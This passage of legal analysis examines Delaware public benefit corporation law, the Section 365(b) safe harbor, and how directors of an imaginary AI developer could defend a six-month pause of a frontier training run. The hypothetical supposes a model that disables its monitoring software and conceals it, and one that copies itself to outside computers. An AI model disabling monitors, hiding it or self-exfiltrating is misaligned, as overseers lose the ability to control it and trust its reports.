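The plaintiffs could win against Tilden Park and King Street only if the committee had breached its duties and the funds had knowingly taken part. Under the safe harbor, the committee was deemed to have satisfied its duties, so Cook dismissed that claim too.

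Other protections for directors are narrower than Section 365(b). An exculpation clause can free a director from paying damages, but she has still breached her duty. A stockholder may therefore be able to collect damages from someone who helped her breach it, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis*. Section 144 also limits what a court can order or award, so the underlying breach may remain. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) advises companies to consider Section 365(b)'s broader reach when planning transactions.

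By the same logic, the safe harbor should help directors against a request for an injunction. If they have not breached a duty, a judge has little basis for ordering them to change course. Cook did not have to rule on this because the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction during oral argument.

The safe harbor does not automatically cover everyone else involved in a decision. Glover and Korn caution that a controlling stockholder can owe duties too, and a plaintiff might sue it directly for breaching them. In its opinion, the court did not address whether the two funds controlled MPower. A similar question could arise at a company such as OpenAI Group, where one stockholder appoints and removes the directors.

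### How much the ruling settles

Later courts give more weight to the conclusions a judge needed to decide a case than to other remarks in the opinion. The conclusions Cook needed were that the safe harbor can protect directors even in a change of control, that the plaintiffs must plead facts to overcome it, and that they had not done so.

Lawyers disagree about whether what he wrote on *Revlon* is part of the court's holding. Glover and Korn treat his rejection of a duty to maximize the price as a holding. So does the law firm Wachtell Lipton, in a memo posted on CLS Blue Sky Blog as *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Morrison Foerster thinks that he did not rely on this conclusion and that it does not bind future courts.

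Morrison Foerster's view seems more accurate, since the judge dismissed the case under the safe harbor. But the two parts of the opinion are connected, because he faulted the plaintiffs for writing only about price, and that criticism makes sense only if PBC directors have more than price to consider. A later judge who thought *Revlon* fully applied to PBCs would have trouble accepting the rest of his reasoning.

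Several other passages were clearly not part of the holding. Cook wrote that he would almost certainly also have dismissed the claim against the committee under Section 144 and MPower's exculpation clause, because the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded bad faith. He also discussed Section 365(c), which limits when a failure to balance counts as disloyalty, even though the defendants had not relied on it.

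His comment on Section 144, which Delaware amended in 2025, suggests that ordinary companies may now have some of the same protection. Law360 notes that the amended section can shield a sale of control by any Delaware corporation if disinterested directors approve the sale in good faith and without gross negligence. A PBC's advantage may therefore be smaller than the ruling suggests when directors are accused only of a careless sale. It should remain large when they openly accept less money for the public's sake, because an ordinary board that did this could have trouble showing good faith.

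*Drakes Landing* is also a single trial court decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court could rule differently in another case. An appeal in this case now looks unlikely, because the losing side normally has 30 days to file and Sidley mentioned no appeal in its September summary. As of early December 2026, no other Delaware opinion on the safe harbor appears to have followed.

The plaintiffs made the case unusually easy to defend. They gave up two important points, disinterest and gross negligence, and sued without first getting the committee's minutes. A better-prepared stockholder could bring documents showing that the directors had never considered one of the three interests. Wachtell Lipton warns that PBC status is "not a free pass" and recommends that boards keep a clear record of what they considered. The court did not require such a record. Glover and Korn point out that it did not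 hold that minutes must address each interest separately, or that directors lose the safe harbor if the minutes are silent.

MPower's committee also faced a much easier choice than the directors of an AI company might. Without new money, MPower would have breached its loan agreements, which could have hurt both students and stockholders. The dispute was mainly among investors over who would own the company afterwards. Cook did not have to review a board that had knowingly cost its stockholders money to protect other people.

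## Testing a pause against the safe harbor

No Delaware court appears to have reviewed a board's decision to stop a valuable project while the company has plenty of money and its rivals carry on. A hypothetical case is the easiest way to see how the safe harbor would apply.

### An invented pause

Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer, a publicly traded Delaware PBC whose charter names the safe development of advanced AI as its public benefit. Two months into a training run for its next frontier model, Larkfield's safety team finds that the model has been switching off the software that monitors it and hiding that it did so. The team doesn't know why. Larkfield's seven directors vote five to two to halt the run for six months while the team investigates, though Larkfield's rivals keep training their own models.

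The halt would cost less if Larkfield could stop paying for its computers, but AI developers reserve computing capacity years ahead. Suppose Larkfield has Anthropic's finances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus for the same $70.7 billion and a total of roughly $900 billion.

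Larkfield owes this money whether or not it trains the model, so the payments should not be counted as a cost of the pause. The pause costs stockholders whatever the computers would have earned for them. If the payments fall evenly across the year, Larkfield owes about $35 billion over the six months. Suppose that 30% of this, or $10.6 billion, pays for computers reserved for the halted run. Stockholders bear that expense either way, but with the pause they get the model six months late, or perhaps never.

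Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $34 billion over six months at that rate. Suppose Larkfield has the same revenue and loses a tenth of it, $3.4 billion, because customers prefer its rivals' newer models. Nearly all of that would be lost profit, since Larkfield still has to pay for its computers. Suppose its managers also expect some customers never to return, and estimate the lasting damage at about $17 billion. The pause would then cost stockholders roughly $20 billion. The estimate of lasting damage is little more than a guess and could easily be too low, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

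Slower growth could also make money harder to raise. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of conditional financing from Google remained after the listing. The chipmaker AMD had also agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. A company that paused might not meet some of these conditions.

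Larkfield could still afford to wait. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay its bills if demand falls short. A board could use the same scenario to check whether the company would survive a pause.

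### What the directors should know before they vote

The safe harbor protects only an informed decision. Larkfield's directors should see the test results as well as the safety team's conclusions. They would want to know how often the model switched off its monitor, whether an ordinary software fault could explain it, and whether anyone on the team disagrees. They should also ask what the team can learn in six months, because without a research plan they would face the same decision when the pause ends.

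The directors need a cost estimate, something like the $20 billion figure, and an idea of how uncertain it is. They should compare the halt with cheaper options, such as a two-month halt or continued training on computers cut off from the internet.

The effect on other people is the hardest to estimate. A model that evades its monitors could hurt many people if it escaped, but a delay could hurt people who would have benefited from the model. The directors should ask how much of the danger comes from Larkfield's own model, since rivals may soon build something similar.

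Most directors can't check such evidence themselves, and the law does not expect them to. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. The same protection applies when they rely on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within the experts' competence. A Larkfield director doesn't need to know how to read a training log. But she can rely on a report only if someone has written it, and the safety team's findings about the model won't cover how many customers would leave.

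Two Delaware lawyers writing in Law360 advise PBC directors to take reasonable steps throughout the process to inform themselves about each of the three interests, and to record those steps in minutes and board materials. For Larkfield, that might mean a ten-page paper and an afternoon's discussion.

A board may have to halt a training run before it can study the cost. If the safety team reports at noon that the model may be copying itself to outside computers, the board might halt the run by one o'clock without any cost figures. The duty of care covers information that is reasonably available, and an hour is too short to estimate lost sales, so the board was probably informed enough to stop for a few days. A six-month halt decided in that hour would be much harder to defend. The board should therefore order a short halt at once and vote on a longer one after studying the matter.

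### Minutes that leave out the cost

Suppose instead that the board had plenty of time but considered only the monitoring problem. Its minutes contain forty pages about that problem and nothing about money. A stockholder with a large enough stake to sue obtains the minutes and argues that the directors were not informed.

*Drakes Landing* leaves it unclear whether she would succeed, because Cook did not specify whether a stockholder must show that directors were uninformed about all three interests or only one. If she must show all three, Larkfield's directors keep the safe harbor because they studied safety at length. If one is enough, they could lose it.

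It helps the directors that Cook faulted the MPower plaintiffs for writing only about price, since Larkfield's stockholder is also complaining only about money.

Her complaint is stronger than theirs, though, because MPower's committee had at least looked for a better price, while Larkfield's board never looked at what its pause would cost. Section 365(b) protects an informed decision. Larkfield's directors knew they were giving up money for safety but had no idea how much, so their decision was hardly informed.

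Requiring a failure on all three interests would also protect directors who studied the profits from continuing in great detail but never asked whether the model was dangerous. They would still count as informed, which would be a strange result under a law that requires them to balance the three interests.

Cook's sentence about the three interests may not apply to a pause. He wrote it while considering how the plaintiffs would fare under enhanced scrutiny, which was relevant because MPower's financing changed who controlled the company. Halting a training run does not change control, so Larkfield's stockholder would probably have to show gross negligence.

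Directors could well be grossly negligent if they never discussed the cost of a six-month halt at a company with $70.7 billion of bills due within a year. They would reply that they had approved the computing contracts and saw the sales figures every month, so they knew roughly what a delay would cost without a separate paper. A judge might accept this from a board that had discussed those figures recently. But it would be harder to believe if the minutes didn't mention the cost, and the directors could have avoided the dispute by asking the finance department for a one-page estimate.

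### Which directors have a conflict

The safe harbor also requires the decision to be disinterested. Section 365(b) refers to "a director" and "such director's decision", so a court could test Larkfield's seven directors one at a time. A director who voted despite a conflict would lose her protection, but the others should keep theirs unless she had misled them.

Most directors own some of their company's stock. Under Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. A Larkfield director who owns stock and votes to pause is giving up her own money along with the other stockholders', which makes it harder to accuse her of selfishness.

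Suppose another director sits on the board of a charity that campaigns for slower AI development. Her vote may please the charity, but it earns her nothing. A strong opinion about AI risk is not a financial interest, and if it were, PBCs could hardly appoint directors who cared about their stated benefit. A plaintiff could still point out that she owes duties to both the charity and Larkfield, and Delaware courts are wary of directors with conflicting loyalties. Her position would be worse if the charity paid her or took funding from a rival developer.

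A charity may also own stock in the developer, in which case a pause costs the charity money too. Rijo reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, which gives him influence but does not by itself give him ownership of the shares or any of their value.

A director who owns a large stake in a rival developer has an obvious conflict, because she profits if Larkfield falls behind. She should stay out of the discussion and the vote.

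The hardest cases involve companies with several relationships to the developer. Zinner lists seven companies that bought stock privately as Anthropic went public. Five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google, one of the seven, also competes with Anthropic and owned 13.4% of it after the listing. The stock the seven companies bought has no vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that stock as "primarily strategic business partners".

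One of Larkfield's directors might also be an executive at a company like Google. Her employer would lose money from the pause as a stockholder. As a supplier, it would still get paid for the idle computers but may sell fewer next year, and as a rival it would gain time to catch up. Nobody could say with confidence which effect is largest, so she too should abstain. If the company had only nominated her, and she neither worked for it nor owned its stock, a plaintiff would need more evidence to show a conflict. Cook noted that being nominated by one party does not by itself give a director a conflict.

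Abstentions need not prevent a decision. Under Section 141(b), four of seven directors make a quorum and a majority of those present can act for the board, unless the charter or bylaws set another number. Three directors could therefore lawfully halt the run at a meeting of four. The board could also form a committee of disinterested directors, which the Law360 lawyers recommend considering at the start of a strategic review. Section 141(c) lets the board give such a committee nearly all of its powers, including the power to stop a training run, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws.

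An abstention or an empty seat can leave the board tied. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) wrote before the listing that the company's chief executive could break a tie, which could occur because one of the seven board seats was vacant. If Larkfield had the same rule and its directors split three to three, a plaintiff would look closely at the chief executive's finances.

Section 144, the safe harbor for transactions involving conflicts of interest, offers little protection for the pause itself. It covers the company's dealings with its directors and officers, or with organizations in which they have a role or a financial interest, and stopping a training run is not really a dealing with anyone. But Larkfield might pay a supplier to deliver its chips later. If an executive of the supplier sat on Larkfield's board, Section 144(a) could protect that deal if the disinterested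 directors properly approved it.

### Paying for idle computers

A stockholder's best argument that the pause is waste is that Larkfield will spend $10.6 billion over six months on computers it has switched off. This is a realistic problem, since EconoTimes reports that some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment even for unused capacity. A transaction is waste if the company gets nothing whatsoever for what it gave, and an idle computer produces nothing. If a rival finishes a similar model in the meantime, the stockholder can also argue that the public got nothing from the pause.

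The directors can reply that she has chosen the wrong transaction. Larkfield promised to pay when it reserved the computers, and in return it received a valuable right to use them. The pause is a later decision about how to use something the company already has. Businesses often leave expensive equipment idle for good reasons, as an airline does when it grounds planes to inspect a fault.

Even if a judge treats the pause as an exchange, Larkfield also gets six months to learn why its model disables its monitor, and it avoids finishing a product it may not be able to control. If Larkfield can use half of the computers that would otherwise stand idle for safety research or for serving its existing customers, the cost of idle machines falls to $5.3 billion.

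Larkfield's warnings to investors would also help the directors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Larkfield had given the same warning, its stockholders could hardly argue that no sensible person would spend money to guard against that danger. They could fairly object that a general warning proves nothing about this model. But the directors need only show that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the halt after seeing the test results, not that the model was dangerous.

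It is hard to imagine a safety pause that would count as waste. Larkfield might halt the run, forbid its staff to study the model and turn down a customer who offered to rent the idle computers at full price. Even then, a judge would probably focus more on why the directors made such unusual choices than on whether the company received anything in return.

### If the safe harbor fails

Suppose a judge decides that Larkfield's directors were not informed because they ignored the cost. They lose the safe harbor, but the stockholder still has to prove that they breached their duties. Meeting the conditions in Section 365(b) is enough to satisfy a director's duties, but she may have satisfied them in some other way.

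If she does, the directors will turn to exculpation. Since 1986, Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law has allowed charters to free directors from damages, but only for breaches of the duty of care. According to *Cooking Caremark?*, a law review article, a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. It also cannot excuse unlawful dividends and stock repurchases.

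The stockholder would therefore try to show bad faith rather than carelessness, perhaps by arguing that the directors knew the law required them to balance and deliberately left stockholders out. Section 365(c) blocks most versions of this argument. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity if the director had no conflict of interest. At a company with an exculpation clause and no such charter provision, disinterested directors who failed to balance would owe no damages. The confusion over the three interests therefore exposes directors to less personal liability than it seems to.

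Section 365(c) does not specify whose conflict matters. Suppose one Larkfield director owned a stake in a rival and abstained. The other directors would keep the protection if only the conflicts of those who made the decision count, but they could all lose it if any board member's conflict counts. Cook raised both possibilities in a footnote but didn't choose between them. Counting only the directors who decided makes more sense, because abstaining would otherwise do little good.

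Indemnity covers a different cost, the expense of being sued. Under Section 145, a company must reimburse a director's legal expenses to the extent that she wins. In a suit on the company's behalf, the company may also pay the expenses of a director who loses or settles if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was not opposed to the company's interests. If the court has held her liable, it must approve the payment. The company generally cannot pay the damages in such a suit, because it would be paying itself, so companies buy insurance to cover some of them. The section also lets a company reimburse employees and others who are neither directors nor officers when they defend a suit successfully (Justia, *2023 Delaware Code*, 2023). Larkfield could use this provision for a safety researcher whom a stockholder had sued for recommending the halt.

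Exculpation and indemnity do not prevent a judge from issuing an injunction, and neither does Section 365(c), because it applies only for the purposes of those two protections. A stockholder who cannot recover damages from Larkfield's directors could still ask the court to end the pause.

To get a preliminary injunction in Delaware, she would have to show that she would probably win at trial, that she would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed any harm from the injunction. The exculpation clause could help her show irreparable harm, since it would prevent her from recovering damages later. But the judge would also have to consider what might happen if Larkfield restarted a model that had been disabling its own monitor, and few judges would want to order that after a hurried hearing.

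A more plausible order would require the board to meet again and consider cost estimates. The directors could then vote for the same pause with a better record.

A short pause could end before a court rules on it. The MPower case took almost twelve months from complaint to dismissal. At that speed, Larkfield would have restarted its run nearly six months before the ruling, even if the stockholder had sued on the day of the halt. A judge who agreed to expedite the case could decide it within weeks, but the stockholder would have to sue quickly and explain why the case couldn't wait.

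### A chief executive who pauses alone

Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive halts the run herself and tells the board ten days later. Section 365(b) protects directors but does not mention officers. Section 362(a) requires the company's managers to balance the same three interests. The chief executive therefore has to balance those interests, but the safe harbor may not protect her if someone challenges how she did it.

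She is also a director, as Amodei is at Anthropic, but she would have a weak argument that she stopped the run as a director. Directors act by voting together, and she stopped it by giving employees an order, which she could do only because she was chief executive. Courts usually consider the role in which a person acted, but no Delaware court appears to have decided the question for a PBC.

A court would also ask whether she had the authority to stop the run. Under Section 142, officers get their duties from the bylaws or from board resolutions. If Larkfield's board had reserved decisions about frontier training for itself, she would have exceeded her powers. If it had authorized her to stop any run that failed a particular safety test, she would be in a far better position, because she would be carrying out the board's policy. The directors could claim the safe harbor for adopting that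 policy.

Exculpation also protects her less than it does the other directors. Delaware extended it to officers in 2022, and JD Supra's *Delaware Extends Exculpation Rights to Senior Officers* lists chief executives among those eligible, if the charter provides for it. But Hunton's *A Quick Guide to Officer Exculpation Under Delaware Law* explains that the clause protects officers only when stockholders sue over harm to themselves, not when the company sues or a stockholder brings a derivative suit on the company's behalf. A costly pause mainly harms the company, so a suit over one would almost certainly be derivative.

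The sums could be very large. If Larkfield loses $3.4 billion of revenue over six months at a steady rate, it would lose nearly $190 million in ten days. The stockholder would still have to prove a breach, and a chief executive who stopped a run after reading alarming test results does not look reckless. But the company's charter would not protect her if a judge decided that she was.

An officer who wants to pause a training run can reduce her risk by involving the board quickly. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2022) quote commentators from around the time of the original exculpation law, which protected only directors. They predicted that officers would become "more likely to take controversial decisions to the board" so that its approval would protect them.

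A board decision need not take long. Section 141 allows directors to meet by telephone, or to act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. Two of Larkfield's directors oppose the halt, so unanimous consent is impossible, but the board could hold a call on Saturday morning if its bylaws allow such short notice. The safe harbor could then cover the directors' decision to keep the run halted. The chief executive would remain answerable for the halt on Friday night, when very little money was at stake.

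### When protection weakens

The pause could be much harder to defend if the board announced it a week after another company offered to buy Larkfield. The halt would make Larkfield less attractive to the bidder, so a judge would wonder whether the directors were protecting the public or their own jobs. The court could then apply enhanced scrutiny, as it did to the poison pill at craigslist, or the version of it that Cook suggested for PBCs. His disputed sentence about the three interests would also become directly relevant.

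The board might promise not to restart training until an outside evaluator agrees. Asking for the evaluator's advice is sensible, and Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on it in good faith. A binding veto is riskier because Section 141(a) requires the board to direct the company's business unless the law or the charter provides otherwise, and directors who cannot restart their own training run have arguably given up that role.

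Promising rivals to pause could be riskier, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, even if they mean well. The safe harbor covers directors' fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, so it would be no defense to an antitrust suit. If the directors knew the agreement was illegal, exculpation would not cover them either.

A six-month pause could also stretch to two years without another vote if the safety team needs more time. By then, the directors' information about cost and danger would be badly out of date. Section 365(b) protects a decision, and it is doubtful whether directors who simply let a halt continue have made one. Larkfield's board should set a date on which the pause ends unless the directors vote to extend it.

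Larkfield's wealth has made its choice easier. A smaller developer with the same computing bills but little cash might go bankrupt during a six-month halt. Its directors could still qualify for the safe harbor, but a judge would be much less forgiving if they had never discussed the cost. They would also have to consider whether bankruptcy would serve the public, since the company's researchers and computers might end up with a less careful rival.

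Directors could weaken their position most by being dishonest about the pause. They might tell investors that training was on schedule after they had halted it, or halt a run because the model was performing badly and say they did it for safety. Section 365(b) protects a decision that balances competing interests, not false statements about that decision. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements under federal securities law, where Delaware's safe harbor does not apply. Under Delaware law, a false explanation could also be evidence of bad faith. Section 365(c) would not help, because it covers a failure to balance interests, and these directors would have lied to stockholders.

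## Who can sue over a pause, or over the lack of one

Most of Larkfield's stockholders could not sue its directors for balancing interests badly, because they own too little stock. Section 367 of the Delaware Code allows these suits only by stockholders who hold a minimum amount, which can be much lower at a company listed on an exchange.

### Two percent or $2 million

To enforce the balancing duty at a private PBC, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a PBC listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so the dollar figure applies at every listed company worth more than $100 million.

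Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), so $2 million of stock is 24,097 shares. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two percent of the company is therefore worth $30 billion, or roughly 360 million shares, and very few investors could hold that much of one company. By listing, Anthropic reduced the stake needed to sue from $30 billion to $2 million, a factor of 15,000.

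The offering closed at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), enough for more than 46,000 holdings of the required size. Small investors can also pool their shares, so a hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, would qualify together.

The number of shares needed to sue rises as the share price falls. If a long pause halved Anthropic's share price, plaintiffs would need 48,193 shares, and a stockholder who had just enough before the fall could no longer sue alone.

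Section 367 counts shares rather than votes, so the business partners who own Anthropic's nonvoting stock could use that stock to qualify to sue. They might have to argue about its market value, since only the voting stock trades. The trustees of the Trust probably could not sue under Section 367, because the Trust's special stock carries no right to any money and so seems to have no market value. They have less need to sue, though, because they can replace directors.

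OpenAI Group was still private in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would probably have made its own IPO filing public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. While OpenAI stays private, plaintiffs need to own the full 2% of its stock, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough to sue but would have little need to, because it appoints and removes the directors. If OpenAI listed its shares, the minimum would drop to $2 million of stock on the first day of trading.

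### Which suits the minimum covers

The older text of Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. A stockholder with ten shares could have tried suing in her own name. The current text prevents this by covering "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty.

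Section 367 still does not cover suits about matters other than balancing. A small stockholder might argue that she is suing over a director's stake in a rival or the board's recklessness, not over balancing. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument. The question did not arise in MPower because the plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of their company, and Cook did not discuss Section 367 in his opinion.

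MPower's stockholders lost partly because they had complained only about price. If she avoids their mistake by describing how the directors ignored one of the three interests, her complaint starts to look like a suit to enforce the balancing duty, which she owns too little stock to bring.

Read literally, Section 367 would even stop the company from suing. Suppose new directors take over Larkfield, end the pause and want the company to sue the old directors for failing to balance the required interests. Larkfield would be the plaintiff, and it does not own the required 2% of its own outstanding shares. A judge might well decide that the legislature never meant this, but the old directors would certainly make the argument.

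### People who own no stock

Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary of its work, but a person who owns no stock cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Section 367 excludes her because she has no shares. Even if Delaware repealed the minimum holding, she would have no claim, because under Section 365(b) directors owe her no duty that they could breach.

The same goes for Claude's users, employees without shares and people a model might harm. The PBC statute also gives no public official the job of suing for them.

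A charity that wanted slower AI development could buy 24,097 Anthropic shares for about $2 million and meet the minimum holding required to sue. Some long-serving employees probably own that much already. But the charity would normally have to sue for harm to the company, and a court can refuse to let a stockholder represent the company if the stockholder's other interests conflict with the company's. A charity that would be glad to see Anthropic shrink is clearly open to that objection.

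Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposed a milder remedy. He directs a project that keeps a register of harms and risks from AI, with 103 entries so far, and he wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to other people. It would report, among other things, who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. The statement would give outsiders better evidence, but to use it in court they would still need a stockholder to sue or a claim under a different body of law.

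### Suing on the company's behalf

A costly pause mainly harms the company, and stockholders lose money only because their shares fall in value. A stockholder who sues over the pause must therefore normally bring a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

This gives her little reason to sue. Suppose she owns $2 million of stock in a $1.5 trillion developer and recovers for the company all of the $20 billion that Larkfield's pause cost. Her shares would gain about $27,000 in value. The directors and their insurers could never pay $20 billion anyway. The plaintiff's lawyers often have the strongest financial motive, because the court may award them fees out of whatever the company recovers. But exculpation usually leaves little to recover from directors who were only careless.

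Section 367 leaves the other conditions for a derivative suit in place, including Section 327. Under that section, the plaintiff must have owned stock when the board made the decision she is challenging, unless she later inherited it or received it in some similar way. An activist who buys $2 million of stock after reading about a pause is too late to challenge it, though she could challenge a later vote to extend it. Courts also require the plaintiff to keep her stock until the case ends, so a merger that cashes out all the stockholders will usually end her suit.

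Because the claim belongs to the company, the directors normally decide whether to pursue it. A stockholder can formally demand that they sue, but they will probably refuse, since they would be suing themselves or their colleagues. Courts protect that refusal under the business judgment rule, and they treat the demand as a concession that the board could consider it fairly.

Most plaintiffs therefore skip the demand and try to show that it would have been futile. The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A judge asks whether each director gained a material benefit from the challenged decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or is not independent of someone in either position. Demand is futile if the answer is yes for at least half the board.

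Larkfield has seven directors, so the plaintiff must disqualify four. The two who voted against the pause can clearly consider her complaint impartially, which leaves her to disqualify four of the five who voted for it. The safe harbor makes that very hard, because directors whom the law deems to have satisfied their duties face no real prospect of liability. Exculpation would also protect them from damages if their only fault was careless preparation. She would probably need to show that several of them had a personal stake in a rival.

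A stockholder who skips the demand must also allege specific facts. Cook judged the MPower complaint under the more lenient ordinary rule, which accepts even vague allegations if they give the other side notice of the claim.

Recent changes make directors' independence harder to challenge. Under Section 144 as amended in 2025, the law presumes that directors of listed companies are disinterested in a transaction if they are not party to it and meet the exchange's independence criteria. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts", according to *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026). In June 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will held in *Ayers v. Foley* that the presumption applies beyond Section 144 and is stronger than the one courts previously applied in derivative suits.

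### Getting the board's records

A stockholder can look for specific facts by requesting the company's records under Section 220, which the MPower plaintiffs did not do. She needs only one share to make this request, not 2% or $2 million in stock.

The legislature narrowed the section in 2025, and Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) shows that this year's amendments changed other sections. The text Counsel Stack reproduces limits a stockholder to a list of formal documents. For a suit over a pause, the most useful are minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received before acting, and questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their outside interests. At Larkfield, she could expect to see the safety team's report to the board and any paper on what the pause would cost.

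A stockholder generally cannot see the safety team's internal messages. To get emails, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. The company may also black out passages unrelated to her purpose and require her to keep the rest confidential. At an AI developer, these restrictions could easily cover the details of how a model switched off its monitor.

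Directors cannot defeat a request by keeping no minutes, because the court may order the company to produce their functional equivalent. If Larkfield's board halted the run during a phone call and nobody took notes, a judge could order the company to hand over records that served the same purpose, perhaps including an email confirming the vote.

A stockholder must make the inspection request in writing and under oath, state a proper purpose, and wait five business days before going to court. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced these requirements strictly in *Floreani v. FloSports* in November 2025. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* warns that a stockholder who fails to verify the final version of her demand, or sues too early, can lose the right to inspect.

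A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. In *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island*, decided in March 2026, a divided Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that appeared after the inspection demand (summarized in A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). A careful news report quoting unnamed safety researchers might therefore provide a credible basis.

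Courts have had little time to interpret the narrower Section 220. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, a December 2025 case in which a magistrate identified which documents a stockholder could have to value her shares. Two weeks later, Wright (2025) ruled for a company's former chief executive in *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc* after the company failed to appear. Neither case tested how much a board must reveal about a disputed decision.

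It is also uncertain what counts as a proper purpose at a PBC. The purpose must relate to the person's interest as a stockholder, and looking for mismanagement qualifies at any company. A stockholder who wants to know whether a model endangers the public could argue that she invested in a company with a public purpose and is entitled to check on it. That argument seems fair, but the company would reply that Section 365 treats stockholders' interests as financial.

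A director can get company records much more easily than a stockholder can. Section 220 lets her examine any corporate records for a purpose reasonably related to her position, and the company must prove that her purpose is improper. The two Larkfield directors who opposed the pause could therefore ask for the raw test results and the emails about those results.

### Opposite complaints about the same board

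If Larkfield's directors prepared properly and had no stake in a rival, the safe harbor defeats a stockholder's claim that their pause destroyed $20 billion of value.

Suppose instead that the board saw the same test results and voted five to two to keep training. Another stockholder, who owns 24,097 shares, objects to models that disable their monitors and thinks the directors should have stopped. The safe harbor makes her suit just as hard to win. She must show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have voted as they did. They will answer that they read the safety report, that rivals were training similar models anyway, and that the company could fix the problem during the run. Their Larkfield stock would not normally count as a conflict.

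Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm worked on Anthropic's listing, expect a PBC board to have "significant protection and flexibility" if it makes an informed and disinterested decision with a rational purpose. The board would have that flexibility whether stockholders wanted it to pause development for safety or to continue.

The stockholder who wanted a pause would also struggle to get a remedy. Until something goes wrong, the company has lost nothing and may be making more money than before, so it has no damages to recover. She would have to ask for an injunction to stop the training run, and a judge would be reluctant to overrule directors who had studied the decision.

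A stockholder who sues over the lack of a pause might have a stronger case if something has gone wrong. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety, even though food was the company's only business.

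A frontier developer whose directors never heard about safety tests would look quite similar. The safe harbor might not protect them, because they never decided whether to stop. A small stockholder could also argue that Section 367 does not apply to a *Caremark* claim, because the claim concerns oversight rather than balancing. Exculpation does not cover bad faith. But Larkfield's board heard the warning and voted. Courts have also mostly reserved *Caremark* for companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking a business risk that turned out badly.

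In one respect, a pause is easier to challenge in court than continued development, because a plaintiff can point to a date and a vote and estimate the cost. If the board continues development, a plaintiff may have no decision to challenge until a disaster happens, though the directors could then face a more serious claim.

### What the company told investors

Investors who feel misled can sue under federal securities law, which avoids the safe harbor and most of these other obstacles. They don't need a minimum holding or have to make a demand on the board, and any damages go to them instead of the company.

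Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which a company files to sell shares to the public. If it contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact that it had to include, buyers of those shares can sue. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Directors can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said.

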